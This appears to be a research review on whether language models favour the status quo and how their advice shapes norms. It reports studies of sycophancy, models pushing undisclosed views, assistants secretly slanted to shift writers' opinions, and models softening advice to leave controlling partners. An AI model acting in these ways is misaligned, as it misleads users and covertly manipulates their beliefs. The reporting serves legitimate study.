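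Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo wrote these prompts for *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026). According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), they built 24 scenarios from four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality), three roles for the user and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and at each step they described the plan as new in one prompt and as already in force in another. Each of six models therefore answered 4,800 prompts, for a total of 28,800 answers. Another AI model sorted the answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

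The models advised going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Differences between models accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that the models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course. That number is a ratio of odds. The models gave that advice only about twice as often, 70% of the time compared with 34%, and the odds implied by those percentages differ by a factor of only 4.5. The researchers' estimate is probably higher because it compares matching scenarios, whereas the overall percentages mix easy cases with hard ones.

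Some of this preference may be reasonable, because people have adapted to an existing policy, officials know how to run it, and repeal has costs that the prompts did not mention. A model could also have learned the preference from human writing, since people show it too. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) reports an experiment in which a large, nationally representative sample rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Participants rated the same layout lower when it was described as planned than when it was described as already there, and this description affected their ratings more than whether they cycled or regularly drove.

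Two other tendencies could produce similar answers. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, was stronger in models than in people. The same research found that models, unlike people, lean towards answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when the user asks whether to leave the call and when the user asks whether to stay on it. The cause may be training for good behaviour, as the article's headline suggests.

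A model that tends to say "no" would reject both the new rule for wind turbines and its repeal, so it would appear to favour the status quo. Keeping the rule also requires no action. *CogBias* (2026) notes that psychologists have separated status quo bias from omission bias in experiments on people. A suitable test for chatbots would be a policy that lapses unless the government renews it, because preserving the status quo would then require both action and a "yes".

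In the Waterloo prompts, the user defines the status quo. Suppose a school board in 1936 asks a chatbot whether to abandon its rule of dismissing women teachers when they marry. A model biased towards the status quo would tend to advise keeping the rule, and would also tend to advise a present-day school board against repealing an equal-pay policy. The bias slows change in both directions, so it is not by itself evidence that a model has absorbed the values of the past.

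### Cars, recipes and heating

The policy questions were part of a larger set of 7,548 queries. The researchers put each query to at least six of 11 models, making 54,888 prompts in total. The answers about recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of status quo bias. About 40% of the suggested recipes were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of the heating recommendations were for heat pumps.

The results for cars are less clear. Models were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative. Suggesting an electric car may also be good advice, since that user probably has somewhere to charge it.

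The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that models recommended electric cars more often to users who said they lived in Norway, where such cars sell very well, than to users in Canada. But in both countries, the models recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them.

A chatbot that exaggerates the majority choice would recommend too few electric cars in Canada, where most buyers choose something else, and too many in Norway, where most new cars are electric. Exaggeration therefore doesn't explain why the models recommended too few in Norway. They may have learned from text that predates the recent growth in sales, or mixed Norwegian habits with those of the rest of the world. Either way, someone who wants to know what Norwegians now drive would get an outdated picture, although the right car for a particular user may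 differ from the most popular one.

Wynes suggests that users ask a chatbot to "make the case for doing something new". He also thinks a preference for the status quo may be useful elsewhere, such as when it favours proven medical advice.

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) found in *Greener Than Humans?* that 31 models often expressed progressive environmental views. A model can apparently favour environmental action when asked its opinion and still advise against a new environmental policy, much as models reject a stereotype when asked about it and then follow it in a decision.

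### Copying what people are said to do

Advice can also favour an arrangement because the model has processed text in which other people prefer it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (*Mimicry Without Understanding*, 2026) tested this with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B that the currencies had exactly the same value but that people preferred one of them, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas.

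The models then chose between a certain payment and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. When the certain payment was also 10, following the crowd cost nothing, and the currency's popularity swayed the choice in 37.5% of runs. When the certain payment was only 5, choosing it halved the expected winnings, but popularity still swayed the choice in 17.0% of runs.

In another version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Since the currencies are equal in value, this shows only that they took the larger sum. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In every written answer, GPT-4o treated the choice as a preference for the currency.

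Yechiam and Tarabeih also told the models about an invented experiment on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They described the participants as either loss-averse or inclined to accept risky bets, and said there were either 10,583 or 43 of them. The models then accepted or rejected bets of their own. The table shows how heavily losses weighed in their decisions, where 1 means as heavily as gains.

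| Behaviour reported to the model | People in the experiment | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse | 10,583 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse | 43 | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Inclined to accept bets | 10,583 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Inclined to accept bets | 43 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

The number of people made almost no difference, though a careful reader would give far less weight to 43 people. The effect of cost was less consistent here than in the currency experiment. GPT-4o imitated people most when a bet offered a gain of $6 against a loss of $5, although rejecting that bet gives up an expected 50 cents. It imitated them less when the gain and loss were equal and rejecting the bet cost nothing.

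GPT-4o imitated the behaviour even when it was labelled a bias. The model's weight on losses was 1.09 without any text and rose to 1.79 after it read the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion. However, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so this part of the study partly measures how closely the model follows that instruction.

The study helps explain how a descriptive norm can turn into a recommendation. If a user writes "everyone in my family goes into the business", a model may treat that as a reason for the user to do the same. The experiments used two older models and put descriptions of human behaviour directly into the prompt, so they do not show that similar descriptions in the training text have the same effect. The imitation also does not inherently favour tradition, since a model told that most people had abandoned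 a custom would presumably lean towards recommending that the user abandon it too.

### Naming the harm but not advising her to leave

A woman writes that her husband monitors her phone, criticises her friendships and times her trips to the grocery store. On the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice, the most popular reply calls this controlling behaviour and tells her to start planning to leave. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, calls her frustration understandable and suggests an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

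van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compared such replies for 11,565 posts. Four models received the text of each post without any instruction, and he compared their answers with the highest-voted substantial comment. The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as the commenters did. The difference lay in what they advised.

His main measure is the share of words and phrases about leaving ("break up", "walk away") among all those about leaving or staying ("work on", "forgive"). The table shows this share for all the posts and for the 153 on which at least 70% of the qualifying comments used the language of leaving. Those 153 posts mostly concerned abuse, infidelity or threats to safety.

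| Source of advice | All posts | Clearest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

In the clearest cases, the models' average was 0.46, about half the human figure. The measure counts words, so this does not mean that half as many replies told people to leave. "Communicate" counts towards staying, even in a reply about communicating a decision to move out. But when two people compared 50 pairs of replies, they agreed on which reply favoured leaving more in all 20 pairs where both saw a clear difference.

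Van Nuenen argues that the models cap their directive advice however clear the situation is, because the gap between the models and the commenters grew as the commenters agreed more. The table supports a weaker conclusion, since the models' average was also about half the human figure across all posts and rose by roughly the same proportion in the clearest cases. The models evidently responded to how serious a post was, but from a much lower starting point. Selecting posts where the commenters agreed on leaving also automatically raises the human figure.

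All four models independently classified 891 posts as involving harm. In their responses to those posts, the share of words about leaving was 0.39, compared with 0.64 in the top comments. On posts that no model classified as involving harm, the models' share was 0.28. Failure to recognise harm therefore cannot explain most of the gap between the models and the top comments.

An inability to advise leaving cannot fully explain the models' caution either. When van Nuenen asked the models to reply as members of the forum would, the gap between the models and the forum in advice to leave shrank by 38%. DeepSeek then told one user "DUMP HER", and it had told another to "RUN" without being asked to imitate the forum. He considers safety training the most plausible cause, although the training text or general instruction tuning could also contribute.

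The four models were cheap and mostly small, so larger ones may give different advice. The forum is also an unusually blunt standard. Its voting system rewards certainty, and its users mostly know one part of American online culture. Friends, relatives or counsellors might have given advice closer to the models'.

This makes the result hard to classify as either following old norms or departing from them. The models broke with the forum's strong social norm that a controlling partner is a reason to leave. That departure may be justified, because commenters hear one side of a story, cannot check whether the writer has money or somewhere to go, and do not find out what happened afterwards. Leaving can also be dangerous, which the comparison of word counts does not take into account.

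Advice to talk, reflect and consider the partner's view assumes that the relationship will continue. If the wife who asked for advice follows it, her husband still has her phone. A marriage manual from 1930 would not have used the modern vocabulary of boundaries and counselling, but both kinds of advice could leave the same person in control of the household. A developer who prefers caution can therefore preserve an old arrangement without believing that wives should obey. The study did not follow anyone who received the advice, so the effect of the advice on what people did is unknown.

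### Does the model just agree with the user?

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is another possible explanation for conservative advice. A sycophantic model would endorse an existing arrangement if the user seemed attached to it and criticise it if the user seemed tired of it, so its advice would depend on the user's apparent view rather than on a social norm built into the model.

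Sycophancy in language models is well documented. In an earlier test described by van Nuenen, Cheng and colleagues found that models affirmed both sides of moral conflicts. Cheng also led *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), which found that such agreement has the effects on users named in its title. Sycophancy also extends to facts. Research by UNESCO and University College London found that chatbots gave way on climate questions when users pushed back, according to Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026). The models in Kunkel's study likewise moved towards the user's stated ideology, although their answers on the environment were generally progressive.

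Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured agreement with the user separately from the pull of the model's own position. They used 220 questions without a correct answer, on subjects from public policy to etiquette. They first made each model choose a side. In new conversations, they asked for help with the same question while leaning towards one side and then towards the other. Two AI judges scored every answer from −4 to 4, where a positive score supports the side the model had chosen. From each pair of scores they calculated

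model's pull = (score when the user agrees with the model + score when the user disagrees) ÷ 2

user's pull = (score when the user agrees with the model − score when the user disagrees) ÷ 2

A perfectly sycophantic model scores 4 and −4, so the model's pull is 0 and the user's pull is 4. A model that gives everyone its own view scores 4 both times, so its pull is 4 and the user's is 0. The table shows the averages for public policy.

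| Model | Model's pull | User's pull | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

On policy questions, Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra were largely sycophantic. Grok was not, as it opened with "No" whether the user favoured or opposed cancelling student debt. Claude and Muse mostly declined to give a verdict.

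Every model pushed its own view more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy questions. Some etiquette examples also show a fixed norm. In one, GPT-5.6 Terra told users on both sides of the question that standing up as soon as a plane lands is unacceptable. Users often could not tell that the model had its own view, because 85% of the replies that argued against the user's position did not disclose one.

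A model's own position may depart from tradition. Claude Sonnet 5 nudged users towards accepting that it is fine to ask a friend how much rent they pay, which many people once considered rude. A model that pulls users strongly towards its own position is therefore not purely sycophantic, but it does not necessarily favour existing arrangements.

### Where the two explanations part

When a user wants to keep an arrangement, sycophancy and status quo bias both predict advice to keep it. Other situations can separate them.

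| Situation | Prediction from sycophancy | Prediction from status quo bias |
|---|---|---|
| Two users want opposite things under the same arrangement | Opposite advice | Advice to keep it, for both |
| Users want the same thing, but it is in place for one and new for the other | The same advice | More support where it is in place |
| A user gives no sign of a preference | No consistent direction | Advice to keep what exists |

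The Waterloo policy questions varied what was already in place, and the models' answers changed with it. This supports status quo bias as the explanation, particularly if a staffer who asks about repeal seems open to it. But the university describes the models as reinforcing decisions that the user had "already made". A model might have praised the existing policy because it treated it as the staffer's own work. Telling the model that the staffer's political opponents had introduced the policy would help to separate the two explanations.

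The relationship posts contain evidence both for sycophancy and for a preference for existing arrangements. In one post, a man who resents his girlfriend's lower earnings wonders whether to break up with her. The top comment calls him selfish, while the model thanks him for his openness and treats his worries as understandable, as a sycophantic model would. In another, a woman describes a husband who times her shopping, and the model does not encourage her to leave. Sycophancy would not explain that response if she already wanted to go, but Van Nuenen did not record what the writers wanted. Researchers could test how much of the model's caution comes from agreeing with the writer by comparing its advice on two versions of the same post, one in which the writer leans towards leaving and one in which the writer leans towards staying.

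Pradhan and colleagues varied the user's preference but always included one, and they did not vary which option was already in place. No experiment here has varied both the preference and the existing option at once.

Sycophancy and a bias towards existing arrangements affect minority views differently. If a chatbot's users were divided as Americans were in the published 1936 Gallup figures, a perfectly sycophantic model would tell 82% of them that a married woman should not earn money if her husband can support her, and tell the other 18% that she may. A model that always favoured the existing arrangement would give the 18% the majority's answer too. The sycophantic model would let the minority keep its opinion, but it would not raise objections to either group's view.

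## Why people accept a model's answer as normal or legitimate

Advice can preserve an old arrangement only if someone accepts the advice. A woman whose husband times her shopping may ignore a chatbot that suggests talking to him about boundaries, just as she might ignore a friend. Researchers have run many experiments on how people respond to text from language models, but most measured changes of opinion, and few measured whether something came to seem more normal or acceptable.

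### Opinions and expectations

Persuasion changes what a person thinks about a question, whereas legitimation changes what she takes to be normal or permitted. Either can happen without the other. Imagine a woman in 1936 who believes that wives should be free to work. After reading a dozen magazine articles, she still believes this but now assumes that almost everyone else disapproves. By Bicchieri's definition, the norm against working wives now influences her more strongly. An essay might persuade her brother that wives should be free to work, yet he might still expect the neighbours to object.

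Researchers can distinguish people's own opinions from their perceptions of social norms by asking different questions. "Should a married woman earn money?" measures opinion. "What would most people here say?" measures beliefs about others' opinions, and "Is it acceptable for people to do this?" measures what people think is permitted.

### Advice with no visible author

Hejazi, Franch and colleagues argue in *From conflict to concealment* that a model's answers lack context about who is speaking, which encourages people to treat them as objective and universal. The reader of an etiquette column, by contrast, can find out who wrote it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) adds that people immediately notice a human adviser's race, gender and class, while a chatbot has no such markers. A chatbot also has no obvious stake in the answer, so people have less reason to discount it. A wife whose mother-in-law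 tells her that she belongs at home, for example, can discount the advice because the mother-in-law may want her son looked after.

Neither paper tested this idea on users, but an experiment on persuasion supports it indirectly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT in the winter of 2025–26. All of them disagreed with most academic economists on the question, and ChatGPT was instructed to change their minds without saying anything untrue. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. One version added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived such a bias. People apparently discount an argument when they can connect it to an opponent, which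 they cannot do with a chatbot's description of a normal family.

### Fluent text and the writer it suggests

Readers still imagine an author when a model's text appears as a person's own. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political issues. The participants then edited a model's paragraph on the same issue until it reflected their opinion. They left the model's text unchanged 77% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

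Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, writers seemed more confident (+7.8), clearer (+9.5) and less angry (−3.7) when a model had helped them. The odds of a reader placing them at a higher level of education were 5.3 times as high. The default style therefore suggests a calm, well-educated person, and people have long been taught to respect such a person's judgement on manners or family life.

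In follow-up experiments, 802 readers could give part of 20 pence to a paragraph's writer in the hope of getting more back. They gave 1.56 pence more when a model had helped write the paragraph. Among 7,996 other readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted agreement 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones. The extra persuasion appeared only where the model had greatly changed how the writer came across, and Röttger and colleagues infer that these changes caused it. However, models changed impressions most where the writer's own paragraph was weak, so part of the difference may be due to poor human paragraphs. The experiments measured trust and persuasion, not readers' beliefs about what most people think.

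A model can influence people even when its manner is neutral. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compared voice assistants with a control condition, using an opinion scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Participants who talked to a non-directive assistant moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" relative to the control group. The shift is small, but people who notice no attempt to persuade them have little reason to resist.

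### How a model can conceal disagreement

Hejazi and colleagues mainly argue that models hide social conflict without removing it. They asked ChatGPT for profiles of ten truck drivers and got a list that alternated between men and women. When they asked about the actual workforce, it gave the share of women as about 6%. They then asked for profiles that reflected the real distribution and got eight men and two women, so the share of women was still more than three times the figure it had just given. Someone who saw only the first list would not learn that men dominate the job, so they would have no reason to ask why.

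Hejazi and colleagues also found that a model playing a waiter took a Muslim customer's order for pork without comment, so they trained it to take such religious norms into account. The retrained model told a Hindu customer that some Hindus avoid beef or pork. When the customer ordered pork anyway, it replied that pork "is not allowed in your diet". The researchers present this as an improvement, but within a few lines the model had turned a custom on which Hindus differ into a rule for all of them.

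Models can also remove disagreement from what people write. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a study in which people wrote essays about whether money leads to happiness. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among those who wrote without one. If 30 in 100 unassisted essays were neutral, about 51 in 100 essays by heavy users would be. People without a firm opinion may also rely on a model most, which would explain some of the difference.

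Röttger and colleagues found the opposite tendency. The models in their study made writers' political views seem more extreme (+4.5 points), but they always received the writer's position as a rating, a list of reasons or a full paragraph. A model may therefore exaggerate a position when the user provides one and blur the disagreement when the user doesn't, which is usually the case with ordinary questions about weddings or housework.

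Concealed disagreement can affect whether people accept an answer as legitimate, because it can change what they believe about others. In Verfassungsblog's *The Memory Machine* (2025), Taha Yasseri warns of an "illusion of consensus", in which people mistake one source's repeated claim for agreement among independent sources. Three colleagues who had each asked the same chatbot could seem to confirm one another. Anyone who disagreed might then keep quiet, as Bicchieri's veiled women did, and the others would take the silence for agreement. Yasseri argues this without reporting an experiment.

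### Do people think machines are objective?

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for a mental shortcut in which people assume that an answer is accurate and unbiased because it came from a machine. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites findings that fit this idea. Participants in one study of medical decisions described AI systems as "objective, secure and impartial", and in another, people thought that self-interest influenced algorithms less than it influenced humans.

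Some ethicists have similarly hoped that artificial moral advisers would be free of personal prejudice. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, critics reply that moral values depend on culture and experience and keep changing, so no adviser can simply apply fixed principles from outside.

If the machine heuristic extended to moral questions, labelling moral advice as "AI" should make it more acceptable. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested this in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, using 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style example and had it respond to the same dilemmas. The 642 participants each saw five dilemmas under one of three conditions.

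| What participants saw | What they chose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | The adviser they would prefer | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | The more useful answer | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | The more useful answer | 53.7% |

The label lowered the share choosing AI by about 7 percentage points, the opposite of what the heuristic predicts. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because the question also changed, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. Participants said whom they would like to consult in one condition and which text was more useful in the other.

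A pilot study also included clergy and academics who specialise in ethics. Those who compared the answers without knowing the sources chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to establish a preference. In the main study, participants chose AI less often after reading the answers on four of the 20 dilemmas. Appiah had given clear instructions on these four, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract, so a non-committal tone can make advice less acceptable.

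Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar reluctance. They had 153 people judge answers to moral dilemmas written by humans and by two old OpenAI models. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. On the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, they agreed with the newer model more than with people. Overall, though, they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not one had. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so participants may have disliked an answer first and then attributed it to an AI.

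People often rate a model's moral reasoning highly when they do not know its source. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate unlabelled moral evaluations. According to Meincke and colleagues, participants preferred GPT-4's evaluations to those of philosophy undergraduates on qualities including trustworthiness.

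People generally trust algorithms more on matters of fact than on moral questions. The machine heuristic might therefore make people more likely to accept a norm that a model presents as a fact, such as a definition of a family, even if it has no such effect when the model presents the same norm as moral advice. None of these experiments compared the two. They measured usefulness, agreement or perceived quality, and people can find advice useful without coming to see the behaviour it recommends as normal.

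### Computers as conversation partners

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued that people unintentionally apply social rules to computers. In one of Nass's experiments, people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably when they gave the rating on that same computer than when they used a different one. They behaved as if a frank answer might hurt the computer's feelings, though they would have denied believing it had feelings. If people treat a chatbot similarly, they may go along with its answers out of politeness or a wish for approval.

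Chatbots seem to influence opinions about as much as people do. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), 200 participants discussed controversial policies in Hebrew with a person or a language model, and their opinions changed to a similar degree with either partner. The study does not show that politeness was the reason, because good arguments could be equally persuasive from either source.

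The sociologist Elena Esposito argues that algorithms can take part in communication without understanding anything, so people can accept a machine's answer without treating the machine as a person. She builds on Niklas Luhmann, for whom communication takes place when a receiver understands something as a message, whether or not the sender had the same thought in mind. A man who asks what to wear to a funeral and gets the answer "dark clothes" has learned something he can use, although the program has no experience of grief. He supplies the meaning himself, from what he already knows about funerals and how mourners react to bright clothes. Esposito's theory explains how a model's answer can work as advice about a norm, but not how often people follow it.

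### Writing with a biased assistant

Writing assistants can influence people who never ask for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested continuations for their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side.

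In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.19). Most participants did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who did not, said its suggestions were unbalanced. Jakesch and colleagues considered whether participants had deferred to the assistant as they might to a person, but found no sign in their comments that they felt obliged to.

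The effect on the posts was more than twice as large (*d* = 0.5) as the effect on the survey answers, so some participants published a stronger view than they held. Anyone reading the posts to learn what people think about social media would have got an exaggerated impression. An assistant might therefore mislead readers about a norm even when it hardly persuades the writers.

In March 2026, *Science Advances* published a larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some with an AI assistant. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Showing people a list of the same arguments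 before they wrote had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggested words, but their attitudes shifted too.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded each person's opinion weeks earlier, which Jakesch and colleagues had not done, and opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Telling participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Röttger and colleagues similarly made 669 writers acknowledge a notice about the ways AI changes a text. The notice did not make them edit the model's paragraphs more often or like them less.

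Yet a warning did work in the conversations about economics, perhaps because it connected the bias to a political opponent, while the notices in the writing experiments described a fault in a tool. The tasks also differed. Someone arguing with a chatbot can reject its claims one at a time, but someone writing with an assistant produces the argument herself and may later infer her opinion from what she wrote. Williams-Ceci mentions this explanation to Dolan along with two others. People may adjust their views to match their text, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily. The experiments could not distinguish between these three explanations.

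In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 participants using replays of writing sessions and analysed the records of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began to judge the assistant's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then elaborated on what it had suggested. They felt in full control because they could change anything. Topics from the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even outside the text that writers had accepted word for word. Some of this overlap may reflect the writer's influence on the assistant, which also takes topics from what the writer has already typed.

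All these experiments measured persuasion, and only in the short term. Evidence about longer effects comes from chatbots instructed to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. The slant in the writing experiments was also deliberate and stronger than most defaults, so the results show that an assistant can change opinions but not how much ordinary assistants typically do.

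### Has anyone measured what seems normal?

The most direct test of whether chatbots change beliefs about others is very small, with only 29 participants. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) put each participant in a group chat with five AI agents, which discussed giving money to a children's charity. The agents' profiles matched some participants' ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, but differed from those of the rest.

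| Measure | Similar agents | Different agents |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the group gives (descriptive norm) | 6.21 | 5.31 |
| Belief that the group thinks one should give (injunctive norm) | 6.50 | 5.35 |
| Average donation before the chat | $0.23 | $0.16 |
| Average donation after the chat | $1.04 | $0.38 |

One participant explained, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same", although the others were chatbots and had no money to donate. The experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that people can perceive a norm in a group of chatbots and act on it. But it had no comparison group that skipped the chat, and the agents argued openly for donating, so persuasion could explain part of the increase. The questions about norms also concerned the agents' group, not society at large.

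Participants in the experiment with talkie came to think less of the morals of people who lived a century ago, so the experiment changed beliefs about a real population. However, they knew that the model represented that period.

Other studies measured what people consider acceptable, but only in dealings with machines. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found it more acceptable after the study than before for people to seek advice (+0.17 points), care (+0.45) and friendship (+0.47) from chatbots, and to share intimate information with them (+0.74). Those whose chatbot had a memory became less accepting of seeking advice than the control group did, so a more personal chatbot did not make the practice seem more normal. The overall rises may also have other causes, such as news coverage between the two surveys.

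Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people what is appropriate when a person or a machine divides a sum of money. People considered it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a human's, but they did not object to machines rejecting offers to enforce norms. They may therefore dislike a machine's decision about them and still accept a machine as a judge of how others behave.

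None of these studies had people read an ordinary answer that assumes something about wives, class or correct speech and later estimate what most people think, although that is the case that matters most for old norms.

### The case for doubting the influence

Many people distrust AI and know that it makes mistakes. In the first condition of the Ethicist experiment, people chose a human adviser nearly three-quarters of the time. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, people who trusted AI less also considered an automated fact-checker more biased, so the belief that machines are objective is far from universal. Talking to a model does not always change people's minds either. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found no significant overall change in attitudes to self-driving cars after people talked to a language model about them.

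Distrust of AI protects people less than it seems to, because they have to know that a text came from AI. Readers in Röttger's study did not know that AI was involved, and they trusted the AI-assisted writers more. People who would not choose to consult a machine may still find its advice useful once they have read it. An assistant's suggestions can also affect the opinions of people who don't trust its views, as happened with those who accepted none of its words. The result on self-driving cars is also weak evidence of protection, since an average change of zero can hide shifts in opposite directions.

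The objection that people have already learned the same norms elsewhere is harder to answer. A reader who grew up among mothers who stayed at home, and saw the same in films and schoolbooks, will learn nothing new from a chatbot's story in which the mother gives up her job. No experiment here compares a model's influence with that of parents, schools or television, and the model's influence may be small by comparison.

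A norm lasts only while people expect others to follow it. If films and schoolbooks have begun to show other family arrangements, a model that keeps repeating the old one could slow the change in what people expect. Experiments that test whether a model's story changes readers' minds would miss this effect, because a reader who already expects mothers to stay at home gives the same answer before and after reading it. To detect the effect, researchers would have to follow such readers for months, give some of them stories with more varied families, and see whose expectations changed.

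## How repeated answers can become norms and return to training

A chatbot's story about a couple with a new baby can affect what people expect even if it changes no reader's mind. One reader may reuse a few sentences in a parents' newsletter, a teacher may turn the story into a class exercise, and a developer may later collect both texts to train a new model. If many people reuse similar stories in these ways, the assumptions common in a model's stories become more common in what people read, including people who never use a chatbot.

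### From a suggestion to a rule

Liapis and Panagopoulos call this process "recursive semantic normalization". In their November 2026 paper, they describe how people and institutions repeatedly adopt, correct, reuse and keep machine-generated wording, and so maintain or change their shared patterns of language and meaning. They build this conceptual framework from social theory and other researchers' studies, and present no data of their own.

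Suppose the teachers at a school ask a chatbot to write comments for pupils' reports. The chatbot generates comments, and the teachers select those that meet their professional standards and use some of them. A few persist because the teachers reuse them the next year or the school adds them to a template. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish generation, selection, uptake and persistence because a wording can drop out at any of these steps. They also count later use of the phrase by a teacher writing without the chatbot as uptake. The language of school reports changes anyway, so to measure the chatbot's effect, a researcher would have to compare the reports with those the teachers would have written without it.

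On this account, generated text has no effect unless people use it, however much there is. Institutions matter more than individuals, because a phrase in a national marking guide lasts longer than one in an email. Developers limit the choice of wordings, since nobody can select one that models never generate. When many institutions use the same few models, their choices tend to push language in the same direction, even without coordination.

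A model can also maintain a pattern without changing it. If a chatbot describes families just as the teachers would have, counting words will reveal no effect, even though software now helps pass the description on. Only records of where each wording came from would reveal the chatbot's role.

A common wording is not yet a norm. Liapis and Panagopoulos, who draw partly on Bicchieri's definition, give three signs that it has become one:

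- **Correction:** editors, teachers or software treat departures from the wording as mistakes.
- **Expectation:** people expect others to use it and believe that others expect it of them, so anyone who leaves it out has to explain why.
- **Codification:** the wording enters templates, style guides, marking criteria or model answers.

Their example is a school rubric, the list of criteria teachers use to mark students' work. Teachers take phrases for the criteria from a model, reuse them in several classes and write them into the rubric. Students may then lose marks for work that departs from these phrases, and everyone comes to expect them. The teachers, not the model, do all the correcting and codifying. Liapis and Panagopoulos offer the case only as an illustration, and acknowledge that there is no systematic evidence yet that machine-generated wording has acquired any of the three signs.

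The term "provenance laundering" describes how people lose track of the fact that a phrase came from a chatbot. When a teacher adopts a chatbot's wording as her own, her students and colleagues trust it as much as they trust her. The wording may be sound, but they don't know to take its source into account, and eventually the teacher may forget the source too. Labelling documents as AI-assisted only partly helps, because people keep using a phrase long after they have lost the document.

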